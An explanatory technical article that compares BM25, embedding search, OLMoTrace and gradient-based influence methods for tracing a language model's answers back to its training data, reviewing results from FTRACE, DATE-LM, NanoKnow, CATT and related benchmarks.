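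The filter still lets stock phrases through. It multiplies word frequencies as if words occurred independently, so a long cliché looks very rare even if it is common on the web. If the sentence about Curie were the whole response, OLMoTrace would keep two spans, and the second would be "and went on to become one of the most important". The AI Economy's *Meet OLMoTrace* describes an irrelevant match in which a span highlighted in an answer about Microsoft's 50th anniversary led to a document about the Soviet Union. With OLMoTrace's final settings, GPT-4o judged 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant, but a document could count as relevant for being on the right topic, even if it didn't support the response.

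Even the span about Curie does little to identify a source, because it is the obvious way to state the fact. If forty pages contain it, including Wikipedia's article, the article has only a one in four chance of being among the ten that OLMoTrace retrieves for that span. A phrase found in only one document would be a better clue, but a short factual answer is unlikely to contain one.

### Chance matches and merged spans

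Almost any sentence will partly match a corpus of this size. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) looked up sentences that did not appear in full in the training data. The matching spans averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, and the longest had 49. The researchers therefore counted matches of at least 50 tokens separately, as stronger evidence of copying.

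Ordinary prompts rarely produce such long matches. When Barmina and colleagues gave everyday sentences to three open models, fewer than 1% of the continuations contained one. When they used the first 50 tokens of a training document as the prompt, 9% to 14% did. But only 1% to 2% of the continuations reproduced the next 50 tokens of that document, so most of the long matches came from documents other than the one the prompt was taken from.

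Barmina and colleagues did these searches with SimpleTrace, their own version of the OLMoTrace procedure. SimpleTrace merges overlapping spans only if the merged span also occurs in the corpus. OLMoTrace doesn't check this, so if it kept both stock phrases in the table, it would highlight "and went on to become one of the most important scientists of all time", which may not occur in any document. A reader would take the highlighted text for a single long match.

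To validate SimpleTrace, Barmina and colleagues used it to search for 360 passages taken from the corpora. It found the original document for 357 of them. The other three passages each occurred in more than ten documents, and the random sample had left out the original.

### What a match shows

A match shows that the words were available to the model during training. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as supporting evidence for it. In their example, OLMo generates the claim that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool finds the same words in the training data. They suggest opening the document and checking its web address, because words can mislead out of context and some sites are unreliable.

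A match also does not show how the model produced the answer. GeekWire reported that Ai2 had found the sum 36 + 59, with its answer, several times in its own training data. Anthropic had earlier traced the same sum to calculations inside its Claude model. Both findings can be true, because they concern different models and a model can calculate a sum it has also read.

An answer can be false even if its words are common in the training corpus. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, counted how often the words of questions and answers occurred in a model's 1.3-trillion-token training corpus. When the model had to answer from memory, these counts only weakly predicted whether it was right. Some of the most frequent answers were often wrong, which the researchers attribute to memorized or templated phrases.

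The same search works on what a model says about itself, including its claims about where it learned a fact. According to The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data*, OLMoTrace linked a model's false statement about its knowledge cutoff to examples in the fine-tuning data.

### When the wording changes

An exact search for "Curie was born in Warsaw" will miss "Warsaw was Curie's birthplace". Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, measured the effect of a simpler change, renaming in computer code. They took fragments of known snippets and gave each frequently repeated word a 20% chance of being replaced throughout by a random string, to imitate a model that renames variables when it adapts code. They searched 100,000 snippets for the originals using OLMoTrace and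 their own hybrid method. The hybrid picks 100 candidates by comparing embeddings, then ranks them by how many short character sequences they share with the fragment.

| Fragment length in tokens | OLMoTrace, MRR | Hybrid method, MRR |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.261 | 0.105 |
| 15 | 0.314 | 0.350 |
| 30 | 0.392 | 0.689 |
| 60 | 0.443 | 0.896 |
| 480 | 0.673 | 0.993 |

OLMoTrace did better than the hybrid on the shortest fragments, which rarely contain a renamed word. In longer fragments, each renamed word splits a span into shorter pieces, which appear in many unrelated snippets. OLMoTrace still improved with length, but much less than the hybrid. The comparison may slightly favour the hybrid, because its scores appear to come from tests that renamed words in only half of the fragments. This difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.45, since raising the chance of replacement from 20% to 60%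 lowered the hybrid's average score by only about 0.03.

Some search tools tolerate small changes in wording. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) search 1.4 trillion tokens for matches in which words may be added, dropped or replaced by similar ones. They used the tool to look for test questions that had leaked into training data. Exact search had flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and the softer search flagged 36 more, of which 29 were real leaks. For eleven of those 29, the training data contained the same problem with different numbers. Loose matching is useful for finding leaks but risky for checking facts, because a search that accepts "silver medalist" for "gold medalist" might also accept a page that gives Curie's birthplace as Kraków instead of Warsaw. The tool also cannot match "U.S." with "United States", because it compares single words.

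Trivial differences in the text can cause a search to miss a match. *Infini-gram* searches for tokens, and *Counting Clues* (2025) notes that a capital letter or a leading space can change the tokens and therefore the count.

A retraining experiment provides the strongest evidence that failing to find an answer's words in the corpus proves little about whether the model learned the fact there. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could reproduce from the first. They deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained the model again from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. For each of these completed passages they investigated, they found near-duplicates still in the data. When they deleted any text that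 shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models still completed about 1%, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. A model that can reproduce a passage word for word without training on an exact copy can also know a fact that the corpus states only in other words.

### Searching for the fact instead of the wording

In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched for documents that answer a question, whatever their wording. They searched FineWeb-Edu, a collection of 97 million educational web documents used to pretrain nanochat, a family of small language models. The questions came from two standard sets, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages). For each question, they retrieved the top 100 documents by BM25 and kept those that contained the correct answer as a string. A language model then read up to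 256 words on either side of the answer and judged whether the passage answered the question.

For Natural Questions, 73.9% of the questions had a document with the answer string, but only 66.2% had one that passed the last check, which removes coincidental matches. For SQuAD, the figures were 78.9% and 70.9%. In one coincidental match, the answer to a question about a women's basketball championship was South Carolina, and the search had found a sentence about another team's loss to South Carolina.

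Gu and colleagues call the remaining questions "unsupported", but this only means that the search found no support in the top 100 documents. To test the label, they asked a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters to answer from memory:

| Question set | Correct, support found | Correct, no support found |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 19.6% | 0.8% |
| SQuAD | 11.4% | 1.5% |

The large gap suggests that the search missed little. If the model answers questions with undetected support correctly as often as questions with detected support, the search missed support for about 4% of the "unsupported" Natural Questions (0.8 divided by 19.6) and 13% of those from SQuAD. These estimates are too high if some correct answers were lucky guesses. They could also be too low, because a fact whose support BM25 misses may appear in few documents, and models recall rare facts less often.

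Finding the answer in the corpus doesn't show that the model learned it, since the model failed on about four in five of the Natural Questions items whose answers were there. In the larger models, accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than fifty supporting documents as on questions with one to five.

### When a missing document is evidence

A search of the training data can refute a model's statement about its source if the document it names is missing, although finding no match for the answer's words does not show that the fact was absent. If a model says it was trained on a particular article, and a complete index of its training data does not contain the article, the statement is false. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) relied on this kind of absence to find scientific papers that a model had not seen in pretraining.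 It collected 1,000 recent papers and used OLMoTrace to confirm that none was in the data.

The search has to be for the document itself, using several distinctive passages from different parts of it. A single passage could be missing even if the document is there, because developers may have cut or cleaned the text, or the training data may contain an earlier version.

The more specific a source statement is, the easier it is to refute by searching the corpus. If a model says it learned a fact from a magazine article and gives the title and year, the statement is false if the corpus doesn't contain that article, even if the model read the same fact elsewhere. "I know this from Wikipedia" is harder to refute because Wikipedia has millions of pages. Even if the corpus lacked its article on Marie Curie, the model could have read her birthplace in the article on Warsaw.

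## How often does each method find the right document when it is known?

Nobody knows which documents taught a model a fact in ordinary pretraining, so nobody can check a method's ranking. Benchmark designers therefore pick facts the model doesn't know, write or choose documents that state them, and train the model on those documents until it answers correctly. Each method then has to find the documents for each fact among many others.

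Akyürek and colleagues call this recipe "novel fact injection". One weakness is that it's hard to tell which facts a model hasn't already learned. The pretraining corpus of their model, mT5-base, included all of Wikipedia, which was also the source of the injected sentences. They treated a fact as new if the right answer was not among the model's top three predictions before fine-tuning and became its first prediction afterwards. If "Warsaw" had ranked fourth before fine-tuning, the model had probably already learned something about Curie, and the injected sentence would be only partly responsible for the right answer.

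A model can also infer a fact from related ones. A sentence saying that Curie went to school in Warsaw makes Warsaw a good guess for her birthplace, but a benchmark that accepts only literal statements would count retrieving that sentence as an error. Benchmark designers can largely avoid both problems by inventing the facts, though invented text may be easier or harder to search than real text.

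These tests also usually use fine-tuning instead of pretraining. The model sees thousands or millions of short examples at the end of training, rather than billions of documents mixed together throughout. An attribution method therefore has far fewer wrong documents to choose from, so a good score may not carry over to a full pretraining corpus.

### FTRACE: real facts and invented ones

Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark, FTRACE, has two halves, one with real facts and one with invented ones. The real half uses sentences from the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. They come from TREx, a dataset that records which facts each sentence expresses. Blanking out a name in each sentence gave about 1.56 million training examples. The queries are template sentences such as "Mishal Husain works for ___", and a training sentence counts as correct if TREx lists the fact in the query for it.

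The invented half has 50,000 random facts about 5,000 entities with numbers for names. Each entity's name has four spellings (for example, "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" and "entity-IV"), and each relation has two wordings. The right training sentence for a query that begins "entity-4 was born in" may therefore begin "IV-entity's birth place is", which has no words in common with the query.

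TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over several checkpoints, was too slow to run on every training example, so Akyürek and colleagues had the methods rerank a small set of candidates for each query: all the correct sentences, BM25's top 100, 100 random examples with the same answer, and 100 other random examples. With so few wrong candidates, the MRR for TracIn and for embeddings is at least as high as it would be in a full search. BM25's MRR is exact because the candidates include its own top results.

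| Method | Real facts, MRR | Invented facts, MRR | Invented facts, share of top 10 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.776 | 0.877 | 52% |
| Embeddings | 0.643 | 0.996 | 97% |
| TracIn | 0.486 | 1.000 | 99.5% |

The embedding and TracIn scores in the table come from the fine-tuned model. On the real facts, BM25 scored highest with its default settings, even though the researchers had tuned the other methods extensively. BM25 would still lead in a search of the full training set, since the other scores could only fall. TracIn's lead on the invented facts is less certain, because its perfect score is for a few hundred candidates, and some of the other 3.19 million training examples might have outranked the correct ones.

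On real facts, BM25's advantage over the other methods is much smaller for an investigator who reads ten results than for one who reads only the first. BM25 found 60.9% of the correct sentences in its top ten, compared with 57.9% for embeddings and 56.0% for TracIn. Adding the TracIn and embedding scores together did slightly better than BM25, at 61.7%.

TracIn also did better on the real facts when it used checkpoints from pretraining, with an MRR of 0.624. This is odd because TracIn is supposed to measure what the model learned from the injected examples, and the model had not yet trained on them at those checkpoints. One possible reason is that the model had already learned part of each fact from Wikipedia.

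The labels in the real half may favour BM25. TREx's annotations are partly automatic and contain errors. For the query "Kenneth Leighton plays piano", one sentence marked as correct says that Leighton, a composer, wrote a fantasia for piano, but not that he played the instrument. BM25 ranks such a sentence highly because it shares the words "Leighton" and "piano" with the query, and the incorrect label makes this count as a success.

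### DATE-LM: the same kind of facts, then swapped answers

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the FTRACE test on newer models, using 285 real facts with ten supporting examples each, plus 5,000 irrelevant examples. Each method ranked the whole training set of 6,708 examples rather than a small candidate set.

They also designed their own task because they thought that shared words gave BM25 an unfair advantage. They chose 20 answers, paired each with one wrong answer, and made that swap in half of the training examples with the original answer. For example, "Italy" became "Canada", so the model trained on the statement that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created in Canada. The queries were new prompts to which the model consistently gave the swapped answer. One model, for example, placed Pietro Ferrero's death in Canada instead of Italy. The correct documents for a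 query are the training examples with the same swap.

The table gives Recall@50, the share of the correct examples that appear in a method's top 50. GradCos compares the directions of two gradients, and LESS is a related method for choosing fine-tuning data.

| Method | FTRACE, Pythia-1B | Swapped answers, Pythia-1B | FTRACE, Llama-3.1-8B | Swapped answers, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.780 | 0.305 | 0.866 | 0.313 |
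| Embeddings | 0.120 | 0.376 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| GradCos | 0.226 | 0.493 | 0.257 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 0.174 | 0.500 | 0.036 | 0.491 |
| EK-FAC | 0.132 | 0.465 | not run | not run |

On FTRACE, BM25 found 78% of the supporting examples for Pythia-1B. EK-FAC, the closest of these methods to a full influence function, found 13%. On the swapped answers, however, every other method in the table beat BM25.

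The order changes because the two tests define "correct" differently. In FTRACE, a correct example expresses the fact in the query and usually contains the same names. In the swapped-answer task, the sentence about cheese is a correct document for the query about Ferrero, although it doesn't mention him and shares little with the query except the word "Canada". Jiao and colleagues consider this a fairer comparison, and for influence it probably is, since many examples with the same swap taught the model to say "Canada". But a sentence about cheese does not support a claim about where Ferrero died, so BM25's poor score here is weak evidence about whether it could find a page that gives Curie's birthplace.

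The swapped-answer task also doesn't show that gradient methods are always better when shared words don't help. On the Llama model, GradDot, which compares gradients without correcting for their length, scored 0.226, below BM25, and embeddings almost tied with the best gradient method. With Pythia-1B, BM25's MRR was 0.771, about the same as LESS (0.772) and EK-FAC (0.766), so it ranked its first correct example about as high as they did, but it missed more of the other correct examples.

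The Recall@50 scores for this task also have a ceiling of about 0.81. The training set has roughly 1,240 swapped examples, or about 62 for each of the 20 swaps, and a top 50 can include at most 50 of those 62. A score of 0.626 is therefore more than three-quarters of the maximum.

Jiao and colleagues also retrained the models after deleting each method's ten top-ranked examples. On FTRACE, Pythia-1B still answered 49% of the queries correctly without BM25's top examples, but only 37% without those from LESS. So the LESS examples had more effect on the model's answers, even though far fewer of them counted as correct. A method that scores low on FTRACE may be bad at finding examples that support a fact but still fairly good at finding examples that influence the model.

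### Separating support from topic

A passage can share most of a claim's words without supporting it. *FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a claim that the media company Alloy Digital reaches more than 100 million visitors a month. BM25's top result put the figure at over 221 million, which supports the claim. The second result had almost the same wording but put the figure at over 95 million, which doesn't support it.

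FASTTRACK was an early attempt to test directly whether a passage supports a claim. It sorts the passages into clusters by their embeddings and has a language model give each cluster a set of keywords. For each query, it picks the clusters with matching keywords, and a language model then judges whether each passage in them supports the claim.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 100 FTRACE queries with a fixed pool of 10,000 examples. They also used VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia revisions, in which one version of a passage may support a claim that another refutes. They scored the results by F1, which combines precision (the share of retrieved passages that are correct) with recall (the share of correct passages retrieved) and is high only if both are high.

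| Method | FTRACE, F1 | VitaminC, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FASTTRACK | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| BM25 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Embeddings | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| TracIn | 0.02 | not run |

The original FTRACE scores were upper limits, and TracIn's near-zero score is consistent with that. F1 and MRR are not directly comparable, but we would expect the FTRACE scores to fall in a larger pool with many more wrong examples.

BM25 also depends on wording. When Chen and colleagues used a program to paraphrase the FTRACE queries, BM25's precision and recall both dropped sharply. With the original wording, its F1 on VitaminC fell only from 0.55 to 0.53 when the pool grew tenfold to 100,000 passages.

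If FASTTRACK fails to pick the right cluster, the judge never reads the passage, and this alone limited its F1 on FTRACE to 0.86. The judge can also lack background knowledge. GPT-4 rejected a passage about Taiwan's premier for a query about the President of the Executive Yuan, which is the same office. And because FASTTRACK doesn't use the model that gave the answer, it can find passages that support the answer but can't show that the model learned from them.

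### An invented encyclopedia

FakeWiki, the benchmark in *DataDignity*, combines invented facts with ordinary prose. Li and colleagues had language models write its 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and events that don't exist, and filtered out titles that seemed to match something real. They then continued pretraining nine open models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters each, on the articles and rewritten versions of them, but not on the test questions.

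The candidates include the anti-documents, which lack the key facts, so a method that only matches the topic will often retrieve the wrong document. Li and colleagues also reworded the questions in four ways that hide the usual clues. An answer counts as traced if the original article or any valid rewritten version appears in the top ten.

The best search baseline had a Recall@10 of 55.7% on the plainly worded questions, 37.3% averaged over the plain and reworded questions, and 12.0% on the hardest rewording. A ranker that Li and colleagues trained for the task scored higher on all three, with 77.2%, 52.2% and 17.7%.

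Even the 37.3% figure overstates how well ordinary search would do in practice. It takes the best of eleven baselines separately for each model and each type of question, whereas an investigator would have to choose a method without knowing which would do best. The choice matters a great deal. For Llama-3.1-8B and the plain questions, one embedding method found the source 33.3% of the time when it searched for the question and answer together, but only 4.3% when it searched for the answer alone, since a short answer gives a search very little to match.

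The trained ranker learned from answers whose source articles were known, using 80% of the articles for training and the other 20% for the test. An investigator would not normally have this advantage, because nobody has such a list of answers and sources for a real pretraining corpus. The ranker also uses the model's internal representations, so using it requires access to the model as well as the documents.

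These results can't settle whether search methods beat gradient-based ones, because the baselines include no influence function. They also leave out BM25, and the only word-matching baseline is MinHash, which estimates how much two whole texts overlap. MinHash found almost nothing on the two models that Li and colleagues describe in most detail, as we would expect when it compares a one-line answer with a full article. BM25 handles short queries much better because it doesn't require most of the text to match.

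### Trying the recipe in pretraining

Sindlinger and colleagues avoided fine-tuning by training small GPT-2-style models from scratch. They trained one on English Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences likely to teach the facts under test. They removed every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as "Warsaw" and "Poland", and sentences that mentioned only one part if that name was not too common.

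Establishing known sources this way was harder than the recipe suggests. The full model picked the right answer for about 660 (20.5%) of the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia covered well enough to test. The model trained without the sentences still got about 400 of those right. The filter may have missed some sentences, and the model may have guessed other answers from general patterns. That left only 261 facts for which the right answer seemed to depend on the removed sentences.

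For those 261 facts, only 26% of the best influence method's top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. On a second corpus, with 52 usable facts, the best result was 35%. The top ten came from about five million sentences, so this is much better than chance, but most of the top results still did not state the fact. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two parts.

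BM25 did worse than the best influence method here, but the main test puts it at a disadvantage. The test takes each sentence's score for a true statement, such as "Paris is in France", and subtracts its score for a false one, such as "Paris is in Germany". For BM25, the words the two statements share cancel out, including "Paris", so a sentence that mentions only France scores about as well as one that mentions both Paris and France. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the true statement alone, BM25 improved substantially. That ranking is also closer to a real investigation, which starts with a single answer, not a pair of true and false statements.

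### Where search beats gradients

Search leads most clearly when the correct documents state the fact and use the same names as the query. All three tests on FTRACE's real facts meet these conditions, and Chang and colleagues also found search ahead when they looked for supporting passages in a web-scale corpus. Gradient methods did better when the names and wording varied, as in FTRACE's invented half, and when a document could count as correct without stating the fact, as in the swapped-answer task. Yu and colleagues point out that such benchmarks differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference decides the result. BM25 did well throughout their own tests.

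The Curie query is close to the case that suits word matching, because few English pages can give her birthplace without using the words "Curie" and "Warsaw", and the query contains both. A sensible way to find pages that support the answer is to run BM25 and then have a language model read the top results, as Gu and colleagues did with nanochat's training data.

Even so, on the FTRACE test with Pythia-1B, BM25's top 50 results missed 22% of the supporting examples, though the training set had fewer than 7,000 examples. A specific article could be much harder to find among millions of pages, many of which state the same fact. An article's absence from BM25's top results would therefore not disprove a model's claim to have learned the fact from that article.

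## Why do gradient methods miss documents that plainly state the fact?

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues published the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), which they built to find out why gradient methods fail. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, on invented facts and varied one property of the training data at a time.

### Two invented tasks

In the first task, Function Bindings, the model learns made-up functions that each return a single fixed value. For example, f7 returns v7 for every whole number. Both names are new tokens that Yu and colleagues added to the vocabulary, so the model can't have learned anything about them in pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents, each 109 to 170 words long, in seven styles such as a tutorial, a test suite and a cheat sheet. A typical query is "The output of f7(67) is". No document about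 f7 contains the phrase "the output of" or uses an input between 1 and 100.

In the other task, Rule Routings, each rule sends objects in one category to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch, based on only one of their four properties. For example, suitcases with a red strap go to Birch, whether or not they are torn, heavy or locked. Each document states the rule and lists eight worked cases. The query describes a "valise" with a combination of properties that no document lists.

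The researchers varied the number of documents per fact (up to 50) and the number of facts (25, 50 or 100). For Function Bindings, they also trained versions with one distractor for every real document. A distractor is a single line, such as "The output of g7(31) is v7", that copies the query's wording and ends in the right answer but concerns a different function. They trained each version three times, with the data in a different order each time.

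For a fact with N documents, recall is the share of those documents that a method ranks in its top N. The table shows the results for Function Bindings with 50 facts. A random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 10 documents | 50 documents | 50 documents, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
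| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| GradDot | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

BM25 does well because the query and the right documents share the distinctive word "f7". On Rule Routings, it scored 1.00 throughout, while no gradient method exceeded 0.32. The number of facts mattered less for most methods, although EK-FAC's recall with ten documents per fact fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of facts doubled to 100.

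Compression causes part of TRAK's collapse. This version shortens each gradient to 4,000 numbers, while a version that kept 126,976 still scored 0.51 with 50 documents per fact. The experiment also doesn't fully isolate the number of documents, because every model without distractors trained for about 1,000 steps. A model with one document per fact therefore trained on each document 200 times, and a model with 50 trained on each only four times. The fine-tuning also lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 16 to 30 percentage points in the three models that Yu and colleagues tested on it.

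### Saturation

The loss in ordinary training is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave the actual next token. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), which compares that probability with everything left over. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to p is −1/p, and the derivative of the negative log-odds is −1/(p(1 − p)). The first is (1 − p) times the second, and the chain rule carries this factor over to the gradients:

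cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient.

The gradients of cross-entropy and log-odds point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct token. A token predicted with p = 0.5 contributes half as much as it would with log-odds, and one with p = 0.99 contributes a hundredth as much.

This shrinkage makes sense in training, because the model has little left to learn from a token it already predicts, but it makes attribution harder. Suppose a page saying that Curie was born in Warsaw taught the model to predict "Warsaw" there with 99% confidence. The page's gradient at that word is now close to zero. When we fitted a mean to four numbers, the number that the model fitted perfectly had no influence, but a language model may fit a page perfectly because it trained on that page. A low influence score for Wikipedia's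 article on Curie is therefore weak evidence against the source statement.

Of the two confidence factors, only the one on the training documents' tokens affects these rankings. The one on the query is the same for every document, because each query has a single answer token.

The factor distorted TRAK's rankings. TRAK starts from log-odds gradients but then multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens. The model had nearly memorized the real documents, so their multiplier was 0.007 to 0.009. The distractors contain hard-to-predict random numbers, so theirs was 0.17 to 0.20. Each distractor therefore got at least 19 times the weight of a real document, and TRAK ranked a distractor first for every query.

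Akyürek and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that if a model knows a fact before fine-tuning, the gradients stay near zero throughout the run, a problem known as saturation. Chang and colleagues saw a possible sign of it in pretraining. TrackStar's top passages stated the fact less often for the most common facts, those with at least 10,000 matching passages in the corpus. The model may learn such facts early, although some of the drop came from faulty queries such as "City is located in the following country".

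TrackStar's MRR was slightly higher for facts that the model got wrong (0.379) than for facts it got right (0.358). This gap is consistent with saturation but probably isn't good evidence for it, because an embedding search that didn't use the model had a larger gap (0.641 against 0.611). The facts that the model got wrong may simply be easier to search for.

### Dilution

A document that states a fact also contains many words unrelated to it. The standard score in CATT averages over all of the roughly 240 tokens in each document.

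Suppose four tokens of such a document state the fact, and each scores 10 with log-odds gradients. The other 236 score at random, typically about 1 above or below zero. The model predicts the four with p = 0.99 and the rest badly. With cross-entropy, the four tokens add only 0.4 to the document's total, too little to stand out when the random scores typically shift it by about 15 either way. With log-odds, the four tokens add 40. This usually lifts the document above the irrelevant ones, but out of 2,450 irrelevant documents, about a dozen would reach 40 by chance. If we average only the ten highest token scores in each document, this document gets about 5.4 and an irrelevant one about 2.1, and chance would rarely close that gap.

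Yu and colleagues tested both repairs, log-odds gradients and keeping only the top token scores. With 50 documents per fact plus distractors, GradDot had a recall of 0.01 on one model. Keeping the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, log-odds gradients raised it to 0.35, and the two together raised it to 1.00. For one Rule Routings document, cross-entropy scored the item names highest and ranked the document 1,499th of 1,500, while log-odds scored the outcome words highest and ranked it 12th. For the six methods that normally use cross-entropy and can score single tokens, the two repairs together raised recall, averaged over all the tasks, by 35 percentage points (TrackStar) to 72 (GradDot).

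Saturation seems to have caused most of the misses when there were no distractors. In that setting, using log-odds alone raised GradDot's average recall from 0.07 to 0.99, while keeping only the top ten tokens, without log-odds, raised it to just 0.12.

Averaging did more harm when there were distractors, largely because distractors are short and averaging favours short documents. A distractor has about 12 tokens, so one relevant token makes up about a twelfth of its average, while in a real document it is diluted to about one part in 240. When Yu and colleagues kept every token but added up the log-odds scores instead of averaging them, GradDot's recall rose from 0.05 to 0.85.

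### Long documents and shared templates

Adding up token scores has the opposite bias, because many weak connections can give a long passage a high score. TrackStar scales every gradient to the same magnitude for this reason. When Chang and colleagues searched their web corpus, this scaling raised the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) from 0.003 to 0.252.

Repetitive passages can still rank highly. When the model wrongly answered that something called "Présent" was in English, one of the top passages was a web page that repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in" over and over, followed by lists of languages that included English.

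Scaling also favours very short texts, in which a single name can dominate the gradient. Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the top ten sentences from their Wikipedia model were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these fragments contained a correct name. Yu and colleagues suspect that the same bias explains why TrackStar's average recall with distractors was only 0.13 even after both repairs, but they didn't check.

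Gradient methods can also match the template of a query instead of its fact. Sindlinger and colleagues found that some top-ranked sentences stated the right kind of relation but with a different answer, and others had the wording of the relation but neither of the names in the fact.

TrackStar corrects for shared templates, which raised its MRR from 0.295 to 0.365 in a search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. CATT's distractors copy the query template exactly, so they would have been a good test of this correction, but Yu and colleagues ran a version of TrackStar without it. TrackStar's poor scores with distractors therefore don't show how well the full method would perform.

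### Do the repairs close the gap with BM25?

The table gives average recall in CATT before and after both repairs, over different numbers of documents per fact.

| Method | Function Bindings | With distractors | Rule Routings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| GradDot | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |

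The repaired EK-FAC and GradDot match BM25 on Function Bindings and slightly beat it with distractors. On Rule Routings, even the best repaired method finds little more than half of the documents. Results there are also erratic, with EK-FAC's recall at 0.87 for five documents per rule but 0.20 for thirty.

One likely reason is that the repaired scores depend heavily on the answer word. In Function Bindings without distractors, the answer token was 5 to 11 times as common among a document's ten highest-scoring tokens as in the document as a whole. No other kind of token, including the function's name, was more than 1.4 times as common. Only f7 returns v7, so matching the answer is nearly enough to find the right documents. In Rule Routings, all 50 rules share two answers, so a match narrows the search much less. The Curie query is closer to Rule Routings, because many people were born in Warsaw.

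Yu and colleagues also tested the repairs on real facts from FTRACE. They picked 50 facts that a small model had learned in fine-tuning, removed up to 11,522 training examples according to each method's ranking, and retrained the model. With the most examples removed, log-odds gradients increased the drop in accuracy from 8 to 40 percentage points for TRAK, from 30 to 44 for EK-FAC and from 7 to 22 for GradDot. Keeping only the top tokens made little further difference.

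This is good evidence that log-odds gradients are better at finding influential examples, which need not state the fact. The evidence matters because the original derivation doesn't justify using log-odds gradients. The model was trained on cross-entropy, so the influence formula requires cross-entropy gradients.

The repairs helped much less with finding the examples that stated the facts. They raised the share of these examples that EK-FAC picked for removal from 17% to 28%, while BM25 picked 76%.

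An earlier result suggests that log-odds gradients can also make retrieval worse. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, applying its confidence factor once per document instead of to each token cut the MRR from 0.122 to 0.001. The document-level factor had little effect on the ranking, so the version that failed was close to using log-odds gradients on every token. Log-odds gradients also boost tokens that the model predicts with near certainty but that reveal nothing about the fact, such as the second half of a long name, and real text contains many of these. In the FTRACE test, Yu and colleagues had excluded the markers around each answer, which the model predicted almost perfectly.

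Keeping only the top tokens may limit this problem, but the investigator has to choose how many to keep. Rule Routings needed more than Function Bindings, and a real corpus has no list of correct documents for tuning the number. CATT also uses only single-token answers.

### Do the tests reward shared words?

BM25 may outperform gradient methods because the benchmarks make word matching easy. Jiao and colleagues explain its earlier wins this way, and the same explanation could apply to CATT. Each routing rule has its own set of property words, which made it hard for Yu and colleagues to write distractors for that task. As a result, BM25 was never tested on a document with the right words and the wrong rule. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for benchmarks in which overlapping words are not a reliable shortcut.

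The labels can also favour word matching. For their Wikipedia test, Chang and colleagues took article introductions known to state a fact and counted any sentence in them that contained both names as stating it, which they concede slightly favours methods that match words. Even TracIn may have benefited from shared words on FTRACE. Akyürek and colleagues found that it worked best when it used only gradients from the embedding layer, which stores a list of numbers for each token, though those gradients also reflect context.

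But easy word matching can't be the whole explanation. In the web corpus, a separate model judged whether each passage supported the fact, so a passage didn't count as correct just for containing both names. BM25's MRR was still about twice TrackStar's, at 0.687 against 0.338. An embedding search, which compares meanings instead of counting words, scored 0.636. And in CATT, GradDot went from almost total failure to perfect recall on Function Bindings with the same documents, labels and trained models, so the gradients already contained information that the standard score didn't capture.

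Gradient methods have real faults, some of which researchers can repair. But BM25's reliance on shared words is hardly unfair when someone wants pages that support an answer, because those pages usually contain those words. The objection is stronger when someone wants to know what caused the answer, because these benchmarks mostly count a document as correct only if it states the fact.

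## Is the document that states a fact the one that taught it?

Comparing support with influence requires measuring both on the same search results, which Chang and colleagues did for 5,415 facts. The rarest facts had fewer than ten passages in the training data that named both halves of the fact, and the most common had more than 100,000. The researchers searched for each fact with BM25, with embeddings and with TrackStar, their gradient method. They searched first through 19.6 million sentences from the introductions of Wikipedia articles, and then through all 365 million passages of C4, the web corpus they had used to train their 8-billion-parameter model.

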